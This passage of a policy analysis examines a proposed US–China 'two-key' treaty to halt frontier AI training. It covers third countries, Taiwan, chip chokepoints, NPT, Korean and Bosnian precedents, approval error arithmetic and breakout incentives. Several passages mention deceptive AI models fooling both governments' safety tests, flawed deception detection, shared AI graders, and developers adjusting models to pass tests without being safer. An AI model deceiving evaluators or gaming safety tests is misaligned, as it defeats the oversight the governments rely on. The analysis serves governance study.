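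West Germany had no seat on the committee but objected loudly. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. Former chancellor Konrad Adenauer compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, a 1944 American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. West German companies also feared that foreign inspectors would steal their commercial secrets.

India objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained countries without the bomb while requiring almost nothing of those that had it. This mattered to India because China had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. France never took its seat at the Geneva negotiations because President de Gaulle saw little point in talks that would leave the superpowers' arsenals intact. China, which was not a member of the negotiations, denounced the treaty as a superpower plot. It would face the same accusation,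 along with the United States, if resuming frontier AI training required both countries' consent.

The co-chairs controlled the text, but other countries still changed it substantially:

| Subject | Identical drafts of August 1967 | Treaty of July 1968 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which the parties would decide on an extension | Italy and West Germany, among others |
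| Disarmament by the nuclear powers | An aim in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith | Mexico, Sweden, India and others |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | A right to use it | The same right, and a duty on countries able to help others | Mexico and other developing countries |
| Inspections | Left blank | International inspections, with terms that a group of countries could negotiate together | West Germany, Italy and other members of Euratom, the European atomic energy body |

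The superpowers made these changes because they needed other states to sign. A treaty without West Germany would have been nearly worthless to Moscow. Mexico had no nuclear programme to give up, so its success suggests that a state can also gain influence by taking part in the negotiations and offering a well-drafted proposal.

The superpowers needed two years to agree with each other but only about ten months to consult other countries, from their identical drafts to the opening of the treaty for signature. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly approved the text by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions, including those of France and India.

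Of the states that had objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, France and China stayed out until 1992, and India never joined and carried out its first nuclear test in 1974. The US-Soviet co-chairmanship of the Geneva disarmament committee ended in 1979, when a larger committee with a rotating chair took over and France agreed to attend.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a mixed precedent for requiring both US and Chinese consent. Two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, led the drafting of rules that nearly every country eventually accepted. But they could not change the treaty by themselves, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties and binds only those that ratify it. The full membership also decided in 1995 whether the treaty would continue.

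### What the MIRI draft would do to everyone else

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives other countries less power than the NPT does. How they would fare depends on whether they joined:

| | Party without a Council seat | Country that has not joined |
|---|---|---|
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs the signatures of a US and a Chinese inspector | Could lead to sanctions, sabotage or attack |
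| Buying AI chips | Normally allowed | Normally refused |
| Buying machines that make AI chips | Needs US and Chinese consent | Normally refused |
| Buying other advanced chips | Allowed | Only with the technical body's permission |
| Amending the agreement | May make suggestions | No role |
| Paying for the technical body | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the agreement, a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from American and Chinese officials but not from French ones. If the Dutch company ASML wanted to sell a chipmaking machine to Samsung in South Korea, China could block the sale, even though the Netherlands and South Korea were also parties. The draft also considers remote controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The United States and China could then together switch off a Japanese data centre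 without Japan having a vote.

The draft's term "other advanced chips" covers any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in phones and many cars and industrial machines. The technical body could authorise sales of these chips to countries that stay out, but a country that refused to join might have trouble getting the chips an ordinary economy needs.

Other parties could attend Council sessions when the United States and China invited them. These guests could join the debate and receive sensitive information, but not vote. Mexico's experience in Geneva suggests that taking part this way would have some value. But Mexico had a permanent seat, while the Council could stop inviting a guest who caused trouble.

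The Council would send every party its proposed amendments with an explanation and hold a review conference every three years, but it would not have to accept anyone's suggestions. A party that disliked an amendment could withdraw only after giving 12 months' notice and giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This would mean dismantling a major industry in the Netherlands or South Korea.

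Parties could take Article XII's protective actions, including military strikes, against countries that had not joined as well as against each other. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and could not annex territory or seek to change the regime. Other parties would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions. If the United States bombed a data centre in a country outside the agreement, that country's allies that had joined might therefore be barred from retaliating.

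The legal basis for enforcing the agreement against countries that have not joined it is weak. A treaty cannot normally bind a country that has not consented to it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence may have to include pre-emptive action because superintelligence could threaten everyone so quickly. Many countries would reject that argument, particularly if they doubted that the targeted project was dangerous.

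### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island as its territory and would be very unlikely to let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Taiwan could similarly open its sites to inspection and declare that it would follow the AI agreement.

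The comparison with the IAEA leaves out whom the inspectors would answer to. The IAEA answers to a board of 35 countries, most of whose decisions need only a majority. The AI inspectors would answer to a council of two, the United States and China, and China claims Taiwan. The technical body would have to pass all its information to Beijing unfiltered, which could include details of how Taiwan's factories work. China could also block the sale of new Dutch chipmaking machines to Taiwan, and the council could cap the number of AI chips Taiwan produced.

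Read literally, the draft would even treat Taiwan as an outsider and presume against selling it chips or chipmaking machines. Negotiators could fix this with an exemption. They could also have American inspectors count the chips and give China only the totals, but China would then have to trust its rival's figures on the world's most important chip factories. Taiwan might also reasonably want a security guarantee, because its central place in the chip industry is one reason other countries care about protecting it.

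### Why MIRI accepts two-power leadership

Scher and colleagues defend a small Council on grounds of speed and of who actually has power over AI. They do not claim that two governments have a moral right to decide for everyone. They also expect other countries to join willingly once they understand that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger them.

India has long complained that the NPT let five countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else. MIRI has a good answer to that complaint in its essay comparing the AI agreement to a wartime coalition, which points out that the agreement would prohibit superintelligence for superpowers and large companies as well as for smaller countries.

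This answer works best at the start of the halt. The United States would still have the best existing models and far more chips than anyone else. Inequality could also return at the restart, when the two governments would decide how large a run to allow and who could attempt it. They might approve one American project and one Chinese project and keep the old limit for everyone else. The agreement would then closely resemble the NPT.

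In a separate essay on countries outside the agreement, MIRI proposes rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions and import bans on their AI services. The rewards would not give members a say over the restart.

The Council could also grow. Scher and colleagues expect that it might admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but leave the choice to negotiation. They say they modelled it on the NPT's "Board of Governors", presumably meaning the IAEA's board, but that board's members have no vetoes, so the resemblance is slight. The existing Council members would have to agree on each new member, which would also get a veto. If, for example, the United States proposed Japan and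 China proposed Russia, the Council would probably admit both or neither.

### Could two powers hold the halt alone?

About 18% of AI computing power is outside the United States and China, which is more than China has. That share is spread over many countries, and American companies run some of it, but a group of rich states would have enough to break the halt.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure for one such group. Its lead author is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft. The paper estimates that the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. Working together at half their top speed, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and match the largest runs of 2025, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about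 five months. The European Union also plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. One of these could do the same run in under four months.

Cost would not prevent such a group from training frontier models either. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading cluster $10.8 billion and then $20.6 billion. Several governments could each afford that on their own, and during a halt they would not have to keep up with rising costs, because the frontier would stop moving. Skills may be harder to obtain, but 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and a halt would leave many of them looking for work.

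Third states could also start from a copy of the best Chinese open-weight model, which is about three months behind the American frontier. Passing the frontier would still take new training and probably some new ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next-closest developer would need a couple of years, and a determined group of rich countries could plausibly be faster. A single country with few chips would take much longer.

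The wait would shorten if training methods kept improving. At the rate MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given run falls threefold each year. A run that needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the halt began would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵ three years later, and 10,000 H100s could finish it in about six weeks. The halt's research limits should slow this improvement, but they would not bind countries outside the agreement. MIRI worries that researchers might move to those countries, and proposes making it illegal for citizens of member states to help with banned research anywhere.

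Together, the two powers would have great diplomatic strength. A country under pressure from one of them can usually turn to the other for trade or protection, but here it could not. Most countries with many advanced chips also depend heavily on at least one power. Washington and Beijing could therefore probably force most governments to comply for a while. Forcing Germany, Japan or India would be much harder, and the United States would be threatening countries it has promised to defend or wants as partners.

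The two powers would struggle most to track new chips. To make sure none went missing, inspectors would have to follow each one from the factory, and most of the relevant factories are in neither country. MIRI accepts this in its essay on non-parties, which names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants alongside the United States and China. MIRI expects that outsiders could not make the best AI chips if the coalition included "China, the U.S., and their close allies". The halt would therefore need the cooperation of several governments that would have no vote on how it ended.

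### What allies could withhold

Four places control steps in chipmaking that would be very hard to replace:

- Taiwan: TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only two or three of its plants may be able to make most AI chips.
- The Netherlands: ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips.
- South Korea: SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Micron, an American company, is the other large supplier.
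- Japan: its companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips, as well as silicon wafers and specialised machines.

Before a treaty, these governments could refuse to sign, keep inspectors out of their factories or withhold production records. The two powers would then have no reliable count of new chips. These governments would probably have the most influence at this stage, much as West Germany did before it signed the NPT.

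Once the halt was in force, the power of states like the Netherlands would mostly help the side that wanted to wait. If the Dutch government thought a restart was premature, it could stop ASML from selling and servicing its machines. This would do little to end a halt the government thought had lasted too long, because fewer machines would mean fewer chips and slower training. To press for a restart, it would have to threaten to supply countries outside the agreement, which could bring sanctions or worse.

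Even the power to delay would take time to work. The United States and China would have enough chips for many large runs on the day they agreed to restart. But AI chips typically last only a few years, so after a ten-year halt both would depend heavily on replacements. China is developing its own supply chain and would depend less on foreign suppliers if the halt let that work continue. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better AI chips, which would slow China but also hurt the companies that give Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands their influence.

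The United States can push back. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Washington has used export rules to limit what the company sells to China. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also rely on American military protection. These states could do more if they acted together, but their interests differ. For example, Japan might want a long halt to stop China from advancing, while South Korea might want to sell more memory.

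Some allied governments have also recently sided with the United States against China on AI. In November 2026 the United States and several partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). A MIRI-style treaty would ask allied governments to give China a veto over sales of the same kind of technology.

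Winter-Levy argues that a position at such a chokepoint is valuable to a country in almost any future, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens its standing. This is sensible advice, but few countries can follow it. Most have no chokepoint and would depend on whatever rights the treaty gave them.

### Ways to give other countries a say

Several recent proposals would strengthen the countries between the two powers, often called middle powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none can match the United States or China alone but that together they can keep some choice over technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to promote such cooperation. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wants AI governance to be central to a charter that a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts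 has proposed for Canada and the European Union. These proposals assume that frontier training continues, but middle powers that already worked together could bargain for a role in a halt.

Five remedies could go into a two-key treaty or alongside it:

| Remedy | Effect on speed | Effect on deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult other parties | Adds a fixed delay, such as 60 days | None |
| A third veto | Adds the time the third holder needs | Restart becomes harder to approve |
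| Larger council, where every member has a veto | Could add months or years | Much more likely, including over inspections |
| Larger council, where both powers and a majority of the others must agree | Probably adds months | Somewhat more likely |
| Joint AI project of smaller powers | None for the Council | None under the rules, but more developers to restrain |

A duty to consult would be the least burdensome option. The United States and China would have to publish any proposal to restart training with the evidence for it, wait 60 days and answer objections in writing. They could exempt emergency orders that tightened the limits. A 60-day delay is very short in a halt that might last decades, but the two countries could answer every objection and still go ahead.

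Consultation would work better if other governments could examine the evidence themselves. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) argues that Canada and the European Union should demand a view into the most capable models, which companies often do not release. Under a halt, the same principle would give countries outside the Council access to test results. They could then publicly warn of a dangerous restart, even if they could not stop it. The draft, however, lets the technical body share detailed information only if its head thinks sharing it may be needed to reduce the risk of human extinction.

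A third veto would give somebody outside the two powers real control, but the parties would have to choose who holds it. The European Union has a large economy, but its foreign policy decisions often require all 27 members to agree, so a single member might be able to block a restart for the whole world. China might also see the EU or Japan as a second American vote, while Washington would object to Russia. Rotating the third veto among regions would be fairer, but a government that held it for only two years could be tempted to sell its consent.

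Letting any two of the United States, China and the EU approve a restart would avoid that problem and be faster. It would also end the requirement that both the United States and China consent, because the United States and the EU could outvote China.

Unanimous approval becomes much less likely as a council grows. If each member had an 80% chance of being ready to restart by a certain date, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would be ready is 64% for two members, 51% for three and 21% for seven. Real governments would agree more often because they would see much of the same evidence. More vetoes would still make the halt harder to end, which some people would welcome as extra caution. But they could also weaken the halt, because under the draft's rules a disagreement would block challenge inspections, budgets and appointments as well as a restart.

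The parties could reduce this danger by using different rules for different decisions. A majority could approve inspections and budgets, while a restart would need the United States, China and most of the other council members. The UN Security Council works in roughly this way, since a resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The parties' restart rule would let third states block a premature restart if enough of them agreed, but no small country could do so alone. Third states still could not end a halt that either power wanted to continue, so the rule would help countries that feared an accident more than those that cared most about the lost benefits.

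Abecassis and colleagues propose that smaller powers gain influence another way, by building frontier AI together. They would pool chips, researchers and data, as European countries pooled resources for the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Members would be guaranteed access to advanced AI and have more weight in negotiations over its rules. A successful project might well earn its members a seat on the Council, since states with power over AI are expected to be admitted under the draft.

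The drawback is that the project would add another frontier developer to restrain. Before a halt, it could make the race more dangerous and negotiations harder, because the United States and China would have to persuade a third group to stop. During a halt, its members could not legally train anything above the limit. They could still use the project's staff and computers to study existing models and check US and Chinese safety claims, which would give other countries technical advice independent of Washington and Beijing.

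## Whether a second approval makes the decision safer

Countries without a vote could still benefit from requiring both US and Chinese consent if the two governments caught each other's mistakes. Two governments that examine the evidence separately are much less likely than one to approve a dangerous restart by accident. But a second approval gives less protection if both governments rely on the same tests, and it may give very little if one of them is willing to consent in exchange for something else it wants.

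### The arithmetic of two approvals

Economists have studied this problem in companies. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared organisations whose managers sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two managers approve it in turn, while in a polyarchy either manager can approve it alone. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, describes the extra manager as a "second hurdle" in a hierarchy and a "second chance" in a polyarchy. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

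A two-key rule is a hierarchy in the sense that training can resume only if both governments approve, although neither outranks the other. The present situation is a polyarchy, because either country can train a frontier model without the other's approval.

Suppose that each government wrongly approves an unsafe restart 20% of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 30% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both would approve an unsafe restart in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and a safe one in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, so requiring both approvals would block a safe restart 51% of the time. These error rates are invented, but at any rates between 0 and 100%, requiring a second approval would allow fewer unsafe restarts and block more safe ones.

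| Whose approval is enough | Approves an unsafe restart | Blocks a safe restart | At least one wrongful approval in ten yearly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either government's | 36% | 9% | 99% |
| One particular government's | 20% | 30% | 89% |
| Only both governments' together | 4% | 51% | 34% |

The last column assumes that training stays unsafe for the whole decade and that every review is a fresh judgement.

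Whether the second approval is worth having depends on how much harm wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals do. Compared with a single government's decision, it prevents 16 wrongful approvals in every 100 unsafe proposals and causes 21 wrongful refusals in every 100 safe ones. If half of all proposals are unsafe, it does more good than harm as long as a wrongful approval is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. If only one proposal in ten is unsafe, a wrongful approval has to be about 12 times as harmful, and if one in a hundred is, about 130 times. Anyone who thinks a premature restart could kill everyone will easily accept even the 130 figure, but someone who expects an ordinary industrial accident at worst, and thinks a year's delay would cause many deaths by holding up new medicines, might not.

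Another reason to require a second approval is that the governments can correct a mistaken refusal at the next review but may be unable to undo a mistaken approval. On these figures, a safe restart would take an average of 2.0 yearly reviews with two approvals required and 1.4 with one, so the second approval would delay it by about seven months.

That delay could be much longer if governments are bad at recognising safe proposals. Sah suspects that people are especially likely to reject good ideas that are unfamiliar, and cites Black and Scholes's famous 1973 paper on pricing financial options, which two economics journals rejected before one of them later accepted it. Restarting frontier training after a long halt would be very unfamiliar. If each government wrongly blocked a safe restart 70% of the time, both would approve in only 9% of reviews, and the average wait would be 11 years.

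### When both governments make the same mistake

The 4% figure depends on the two governments making unrelated mistakes. If they always reached the same judgement, the second approval would change nothing, and the error rates would stay at 20% and 30%. Their mistakes are probably partly correlated. If each government wrongly approves with probability e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both do so is e² + ρe(1 − e). With e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 12%, three times the rate for unrelated mistakes.

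The two governments could easily make the same mistakes. They might run the same safety tests or depend on results from the same company, and under the MIRI draft both would receive the technical body's information. Their scientists also read the same research, so if the standard method for detecting deceptive models had a flaw, experts in both countries would probably miss it.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how often AI models make the same mistakes by having 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions, for a total of 174,384 votes. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation in underlying leanings was about 0.6. If the two governments' mistakes were linked that strongly, with the same 20% and 30% error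 rates, Li and Hai's basic formula would give about a 10% chance of approving an unsafe restart and a 43% chance of blocking a safe one.

American and Chinese officials might disagree more than two chatbots do. But testers might well use AI models to grade safety tests, and in Li and Hai's data, repeated votes by the same model were nearly identical. If both governments used the same model as a grader, the second set of grades would add little to the first.

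Agreement between the governments can even be misleading. Suppose that half of all proposed restarts are unsafe, and that each government approves 20% of the unsafe ones and 70% of the safe ones. A restart approved by one government then has a 22% chance of being unsafe, which falls to about 8% if both approve and their errors are unrelated. But if a deceptive model always fools either both governments or neither, while their mistakes about safe models remain unrelated, they jointly approve 20% of unsafe restarts and 49% of safe ones. The chance that a jointly approved restart is unsafe is then 29%, because the only restarts the second government blocks after the first has approved them are safe. Li and Hai warn more generally that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when judges' errors are more closely linked for bad cases than for good ones.

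Adding more experts would not solve the problem. *SoK* (2026), a paper on economic infrastructure for AI agents, proves that enlarging a majority-vote committee cannot by itself guarantee an error rate below ρ times e. Unanimous committees have the same limit. Suppose the members of a unanimous committee all follow a single judgement half the time (ρ = 0.5) and judge separately otherwise. If each member wrongly approves 20% of unsafe restarts (e = 0.2), a committee of two approves 12% of them, and a committee of a thousand still approves 10%.

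Sharing evidence makes each government better informed, but it also makes them more likely to make the same mistakes, so it has to reduce each government's errors a lot to outweigh that effect. If each has a wrongful approval rate of 20% and their errors are uncorrelated, the joint rate is 4%. If sharing evidence raised the correlation to 0.5, each government would need to cut its own rate to about 7% to keep the joint rate at 4%. A sensible compromise might be to give both governments access to the same models, but have each design its own tests and record a verdict before seeing the other's.

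A government may also be less careful if it knows that another has to approve. Sah notes that a manager should typically set a lower bar in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, because in a hierarchy another check follows. Too much leniency would cancel the benefit of the second approval. If each government approved 45% of unsafe restarts instead of 20%, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 20%, the same share as one careful government acting alone.

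### Asking again every year

A 4% chance of error at each yearly review gives a 34% chance of at least one error over ten years. If the two governments' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten-year figure is 72%. Both figures are probably too high, because each year's review would resemble the last. A government that had good reasons to refuse in 2035 would probably refuse again in 2036 if nothing had changed. If neither government's judgement ever changed, the 34% figure would fall to 4%.

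The people who want a restart can choose when to ask, and they could wait for a recession or a new president. Companies could also adjust a model until it passed the test it had failed, without making it any safer.

Reviewing the question every five years would reduce the chance of a wrongful approval in a decade from 34% to 8%. It would also increase the average wait for a safe restart from two years to about ten. It might be better to allow a proposal to be resubmitted at any time, but only with new evidence that addresses the reasons for the last refusal.

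### When the governments want different things

The calculations above assume that both governments want a safe restart and disagree only when one of them makes a mistake. But the governments may also want different things. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. He argues in *Veto Players* that policies become harder to change as the number of veto players rises or their preferences move apart. *Veto players in presidential regimes* explains that a new policy can replace the old one only if every veto player prefers it.

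Consider the training limit. Suppose it is 10²⁴ FLOP, the United States would like 10²⁶, and each government prefers whichever limit is closer to its ideal, counted in powers of ten. The United States would then accept any increase up to 10²⁸. The changes that both would accept depend on what China wants:

| China's ideal limit | New limits that both governments prefer to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Anything up to 10²⁸ |
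| 10²⁵ | Anything up to 10²⁶ |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | Anything up to about 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁴ or lower | None |

In the last row, the limit would stay at 10²⁴ even if American and Chinese scientists agreed on every fact about safety. China might want a low limit because it fears AI more, or because it has fewer chips and would fall behind if training resumed. The United States would struggle to tell which motive was behind China's position, since China could give the same safety reasons in both cases.

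### Using consent to get something else

A government can also withhold its consent to get concessions on unrelated matters. Suppose both governments know that a restart would be safe, and that it would be worth $200 billion a year to the United States and $50 billion to China. China could approve at once, or it could refuse until the United States cut tariffs. If the cut were worth $60 billion a year to China and cost the United States $80 billion, both would still gain from the deal. But each year they spent negotiating would cost them a combined $250 billion, and other countries would also go without any benefits of better models.

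China's threat would be believable only if it could bear the delay. In this example, China loses $50 billion for each year it refuses, to gain a concession worth $60 billion a year afterwards, so a short refusal could easily pay off. The country that benefits less from a restart has the stronger bargaining position, because waiting costs it less.

A government might also consent to a restart it thinks is unsafe to get something else it wants, in which case only the other government would have judged the restart safe. For example, a Chinese leader might overrule scientists who advised against restarting if the United States stopped selling arms to Taiwan, and an American president might ignore a safety warning in return for a large trade deal before an election.

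Even occasional deals of this kind would matter. If one government sold its approval in a quarter of the cases where it saw a danger, its own rate of wrongful approval would double from 20% to 40%, and the joint rate would double from the original 4% to 8%. If it instead withheld its approval in a quarter of the cases where it considered a restart safe, the two-key rule would block 63% of safe restarts, up from the original 51%.

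Some side deals would make a restart safer. The United States could offer China more inspectors at American data centres, or a right to test each new model. A treaty could try to discourage deals that would not make it safer by requiring each government to publish its technical reasons before it votes. A leader who suddenly changed position after a trade summit would then have to explain why. But governments can still link issues privately, especially when they discuss AI during trade talks, as they did in September 2026.

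### Korea: a dispute over whom to consult

The US–Soviet Joint Commission on Korea shows how a veto over procedure can decide the result. At the end of the Second World War, Soviet troops occupied the north of Korea and American troops the south. In December 1945, the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers agreed in Moscow that the two military commands should form a commission to consult Korean parties and help set up a single provisional government. Four outside powers would then supervise the country under a temporary trusteeship. The commission could act only if both delegations agreed.

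The US-Soviet Joint Commission began work in Seoul in March 1946. The Soviet delegation asked to consult only those parties that accepted the Moscow decision, and the American delegation refused, according to the Soviet delegation's own account, *General-Colonel T. Shtykov to Cde. V.M. Molotov* (1946). The condition sounded neutral but strongly favoured Korea's Communists. The Soviet authorities had told them to support the decision while every other party was denouncing it, as the historian Kathryn Weathersby explains in *The Division of Korea, 1945-1948, Post # 19*.

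The delegations tried a compromise under which a Korean group could take part if it signed a declaration to uphold the aims of the Moscow decision and cooperate with the commission. The declaration left out the word "trusteeship", but Soviet officials argued that it covered trusteeship anyway (Caprio 2020, in *Доклады Международного конгресса ИИСАА. Т. 1*). The talks stopped in May after less than two months. Shtykov blamed Korea's right-wing parties, but the commentary in the Wilson Center's *The Shtykov Report on the First Session of the Soviet-American Joint Commission* rejects this and argues that the Soviet delegation had misread the Moscow agreement.

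A year later the two governments changed the rule so that the commission would consult any group that had not "fomented or instigated" active opposition to its work, as Weathersby describes in *The Division of Korea, 1945-1948 Post #31*. When the commission met again in May 1947, the delegations argued instead about whether opposition meant only mass protests or included speeches as well. Caprio reports that the Soviet side struck 24 parties and organisations off the list, and that the American side calculated this would exclude as many as 15 million people, half of all Koreans.

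The commission never produced a Korean government. The United States took the question to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected this as a solution, according to a Caprio paper in *XXX Международный конгресс ИИСАА* (2019). By the end of 1948 Korea had two rival governments, and in 1950 they went to war.

The commission's failure does not show how often two governments would misjudge a danger, because the commission was not trying to detect one. The rules for gathering evidence are a closer parallel. If restarting AI training required an expert consensus, each government could try to exclude the other's experts by setting a condition that sounded reasonable. The United States might accept only scientists who were free to criticise their government, and China might accept only those with no ties to American AI companies. Either government could then delay a restart for years without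 voting against it.

Korea also shows that a veto doesn't preserve the status quo if each side can change it alone. The United States began preparing for separate elections in the south during a recess in the talks. American and Chinese companies would likewise keep their chips and engineers during a training halt. If the two governments argued for long enough about what counted as safe, each might restart training separately.

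### Bosnia: two keys for air strikes

The dual key was adopted again in Bosnia in 1993, where Bosnian Serb forces were attacking towns that the UN Security Council had declared safe areas. The UN had lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground, and NATO had aircraft. On 9 August, NATO's governing council agreed that air strikes would need consent from both the UN force commander and NATO's southern commander, according to the United Nations' *Srebrenica Report* (1999). The UN Secretary-General also had to authorise the first use of air power.

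| When and where | What somebody requested | Who held it up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1994, Bihać | Air support for French peacekeepers under tank fire | Officials who took too long to approve it | No air support |
| April 1994, Goražde | Continued air support against Serb forces | NATO's commander, who ruled out further attacks on targets such as tanks after losing an aircraft | A ceasefire announcement, then more Serb advances |
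| May 1995, Sarajevo | Strikes after a mortar round killed 11 people | Yasushi Akashi, the UN's special representative | No strikes, and more fighting |
| Late May 1995, Sarajevo | Strikes after Serb forces ignored a deadline on heavy weapons | Nobody | Over 400 UN staff taken hostage or trapped, and 71 people killed by shelling in Tuzla |
| July 1995, Srebrenica | Air support against the Serb advance | The UN chain of command, which turned down at least three requests | Two bombs, after Serb forces had entered the town |

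After Srebrenica fell, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys. It is unclear whether earlier air strikes would have saved the town, but the UN's own report concludes that the UN did not fully use its one real deterrent.

The two key-holders, NATO and the UN, disagreed mostly because they had different things to lose. NATO had pilots in the air, while the UN had peacekeepers within reach of Serb guns. According to the United Nations report, UN officials feared that strikes would draw the UN into the war, escalate beyond its control, disrupt aid and provoke reprisals against its troops. The hostage-taking in May 1995 showed that the last fear was reasonable. But the people of Srebrenica had no say in the decision, and the UN's key protected them less well than it protected the peacekeepers.

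The Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, also used the hostages to bargain, drafting an agreement that tied their release to an end to air strikes. The UN force commander said he had refused to sign it, and the UN's inquiry found no evidence of a secret deal. Even so, UN commanders told their troops to put their own safety ahead of the mission for the time being. Someone outside a two-key arrangement can therefore weaken it by threatening whichever key-holder is more exposed.

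In practice, the second key also required several approvals, because a request from Srebrenica had to pass through UN offices in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb. On the morning the town fell, one request may have been delayed by half an hour because somebody considered the form incomplete, because it was the wrong form, or because the fax lines were down. American and Chinese decisions on a restart would also pass through many offices. If three offices in each country had to approve, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the system would block a safe restart 47% of the time.

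The UN and NATO changed their procedures twice while still requiring both organisations to approve air strikes. The Moscow Times' *NATO, UN Split on Use Of Air Strikes* reported that NATO's defence ministers wanted immediate strikes without warning and against several targets, but Akashi did not fully agree. In October 1994 the two organisations compromised, agreeing that they would normally authorise several targets for each strike and, in principle, stop giving warning of specific attacks (NATO, 1994).

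The second change came two weeks after Srebrenica fell. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 July 1995 from the Secretary-General* (1995), Boutros Boutros-Ghali kept the dual key but gave the UN's half of the decision on air strikes to its military commander. NATO's council had just widened the range of targets its aircraft could attack if both NATO and UN commanders saw a serious threat. On 30 August NATO began a campaign of more than 3,000 flights, which, along with Croatian and Bosnian government ground offensives, helped end the war.

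Former officials and others who met in 2015 agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Srebrenica rapporteur report* (2015). But the August campaign also took place under a dual key. By then, someone who could decide quickly held the UN's key, and the Secretary-General had publicly backed a firm response. Who must consent, and what they stand to lose by consenting, can therefore matter as much as how many must consent.

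Bosnia is a poor guide to a restart decision in one important respect. Refusing an air strike left civilians under attack, whereas refusing to restart AI training would keep in place the halt that a cautious government wants. The UN and NATO were also partners with hours to decide, while the United States and China would be rivals with months or years.

The comparison fits inspections much better. If either government used its veto under the MIRI draft to block a visit to a suspected data centre, any violation there could continue, much as the Serb attacks did after the UN's refusals.

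## Whether both powers would keep to the halt

A second approval can block a dangerous restart only if both governments obey a refusal. A government that wanted to resume training but could not get its rival's consent might do so in secret. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that the longer a halt lasts, the harder it becomes to deter a secret restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have paused frontier training while their data centres keep growing. The extra chips would let a cheat move faster, so its rival would have less time to respond.

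### How fast a follower catches a paused leader

In the model, one country leads and the other follows six months behind. Computing power doubles every six months, so after t months a country that started with K₀ has:

K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

Extra chips bring diminishing returns. Quadrupling the computing power of a research programme only doubles its pace, so research capacity doubles once a year.

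The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

progress per month = a × p × 2^(t/12) + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here, a is the follower's initial research speed, and p rises as its models get better at helping with research. In the second term, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, which at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

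If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag, because as the gap closes it has less to learn from the leader and must rely more on its own slower research. Gan took the lag and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgements and chose the other numbers to fit them, so the 81% is not a measurement.

If both countries pause and comply, the gap between their models stays the same, but their chips multiply. A follower that began cheating in month 12 would have twice its original research capacity and would catch up in 8.6 months. By month 24 its capacity would have quadrupled, and it would need only 5.74 months. If the leader can restart at once, this catch-up time is its response window, which shrinks as the pause continues.

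### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan then asks whether each government would rather comply or cheat. Each outcome has a value on an arbitrary scale, the same for both countries:

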